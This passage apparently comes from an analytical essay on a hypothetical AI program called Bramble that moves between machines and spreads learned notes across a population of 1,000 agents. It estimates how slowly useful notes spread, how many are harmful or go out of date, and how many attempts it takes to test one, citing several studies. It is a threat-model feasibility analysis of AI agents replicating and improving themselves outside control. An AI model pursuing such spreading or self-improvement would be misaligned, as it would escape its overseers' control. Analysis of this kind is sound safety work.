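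A line with a 5% advantage that takes hold still needs about 35 days to grow from one agent to half the population. It can pick up a second useful note before the first has finished spreading, but useful notes in separate lines compete, and most of them are lost. Unless the agents share notes across lines, 90 days would allow only a handful of successive improvements, far fewer than 360.

Many notes will also be useless or harmful. Piao and colleagues tested 36 finished skills, and 10 made the agent perform worse on new tasks than it did with no skill. Of the 21 that had helped on practice tasks, five kept the full gain, 13 kept part of it and three kept none. *DAEDALUS* (2026) reports that memory built only from exploring an environment made agents worse, while lessons that an agent had tested by attempting tasks made them better.

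Notes can also go out of date, which matters for a program that moves between machines. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents that relied on their own experience of a system that had since changed succeeded in 46% of runs. Agents given a history written by the researchers, which included a step for checking the result, succeeded in 88%. Part of the difference was habit, as agents checked their first change 30% of the time after their own experience and 84% of the time after the written history. A Bramble that inherited notes from 20 earlier machines might act confidently on facts that were no longer true.

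Bramble could test its notes before passing them on, but that takes time. Piao and colleagues found that a language model that read only the text ranked finished skills fairly well, agreeing with the test results in 86% of pairs, but predicted the effect of a single edit poorly. Bramble would therefore have to try the edit out. By the usual statistical standards, showing that a note raises success from 50% to 55% takes about 1,600 attempts with the note and another 1,600 without it.

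If each of the 1,000 agents makes one attempt per generation, testing one such note occupies the whole population for about 19 hours. In 90 days the agents could test roughly 110 notes in sequence, but they would write 360,000. A note with a large effect, such as raising success from 50% to 70%, would stand out after about 100 attempts with the note and 100 without it, so the agents could confirm it within one generation.
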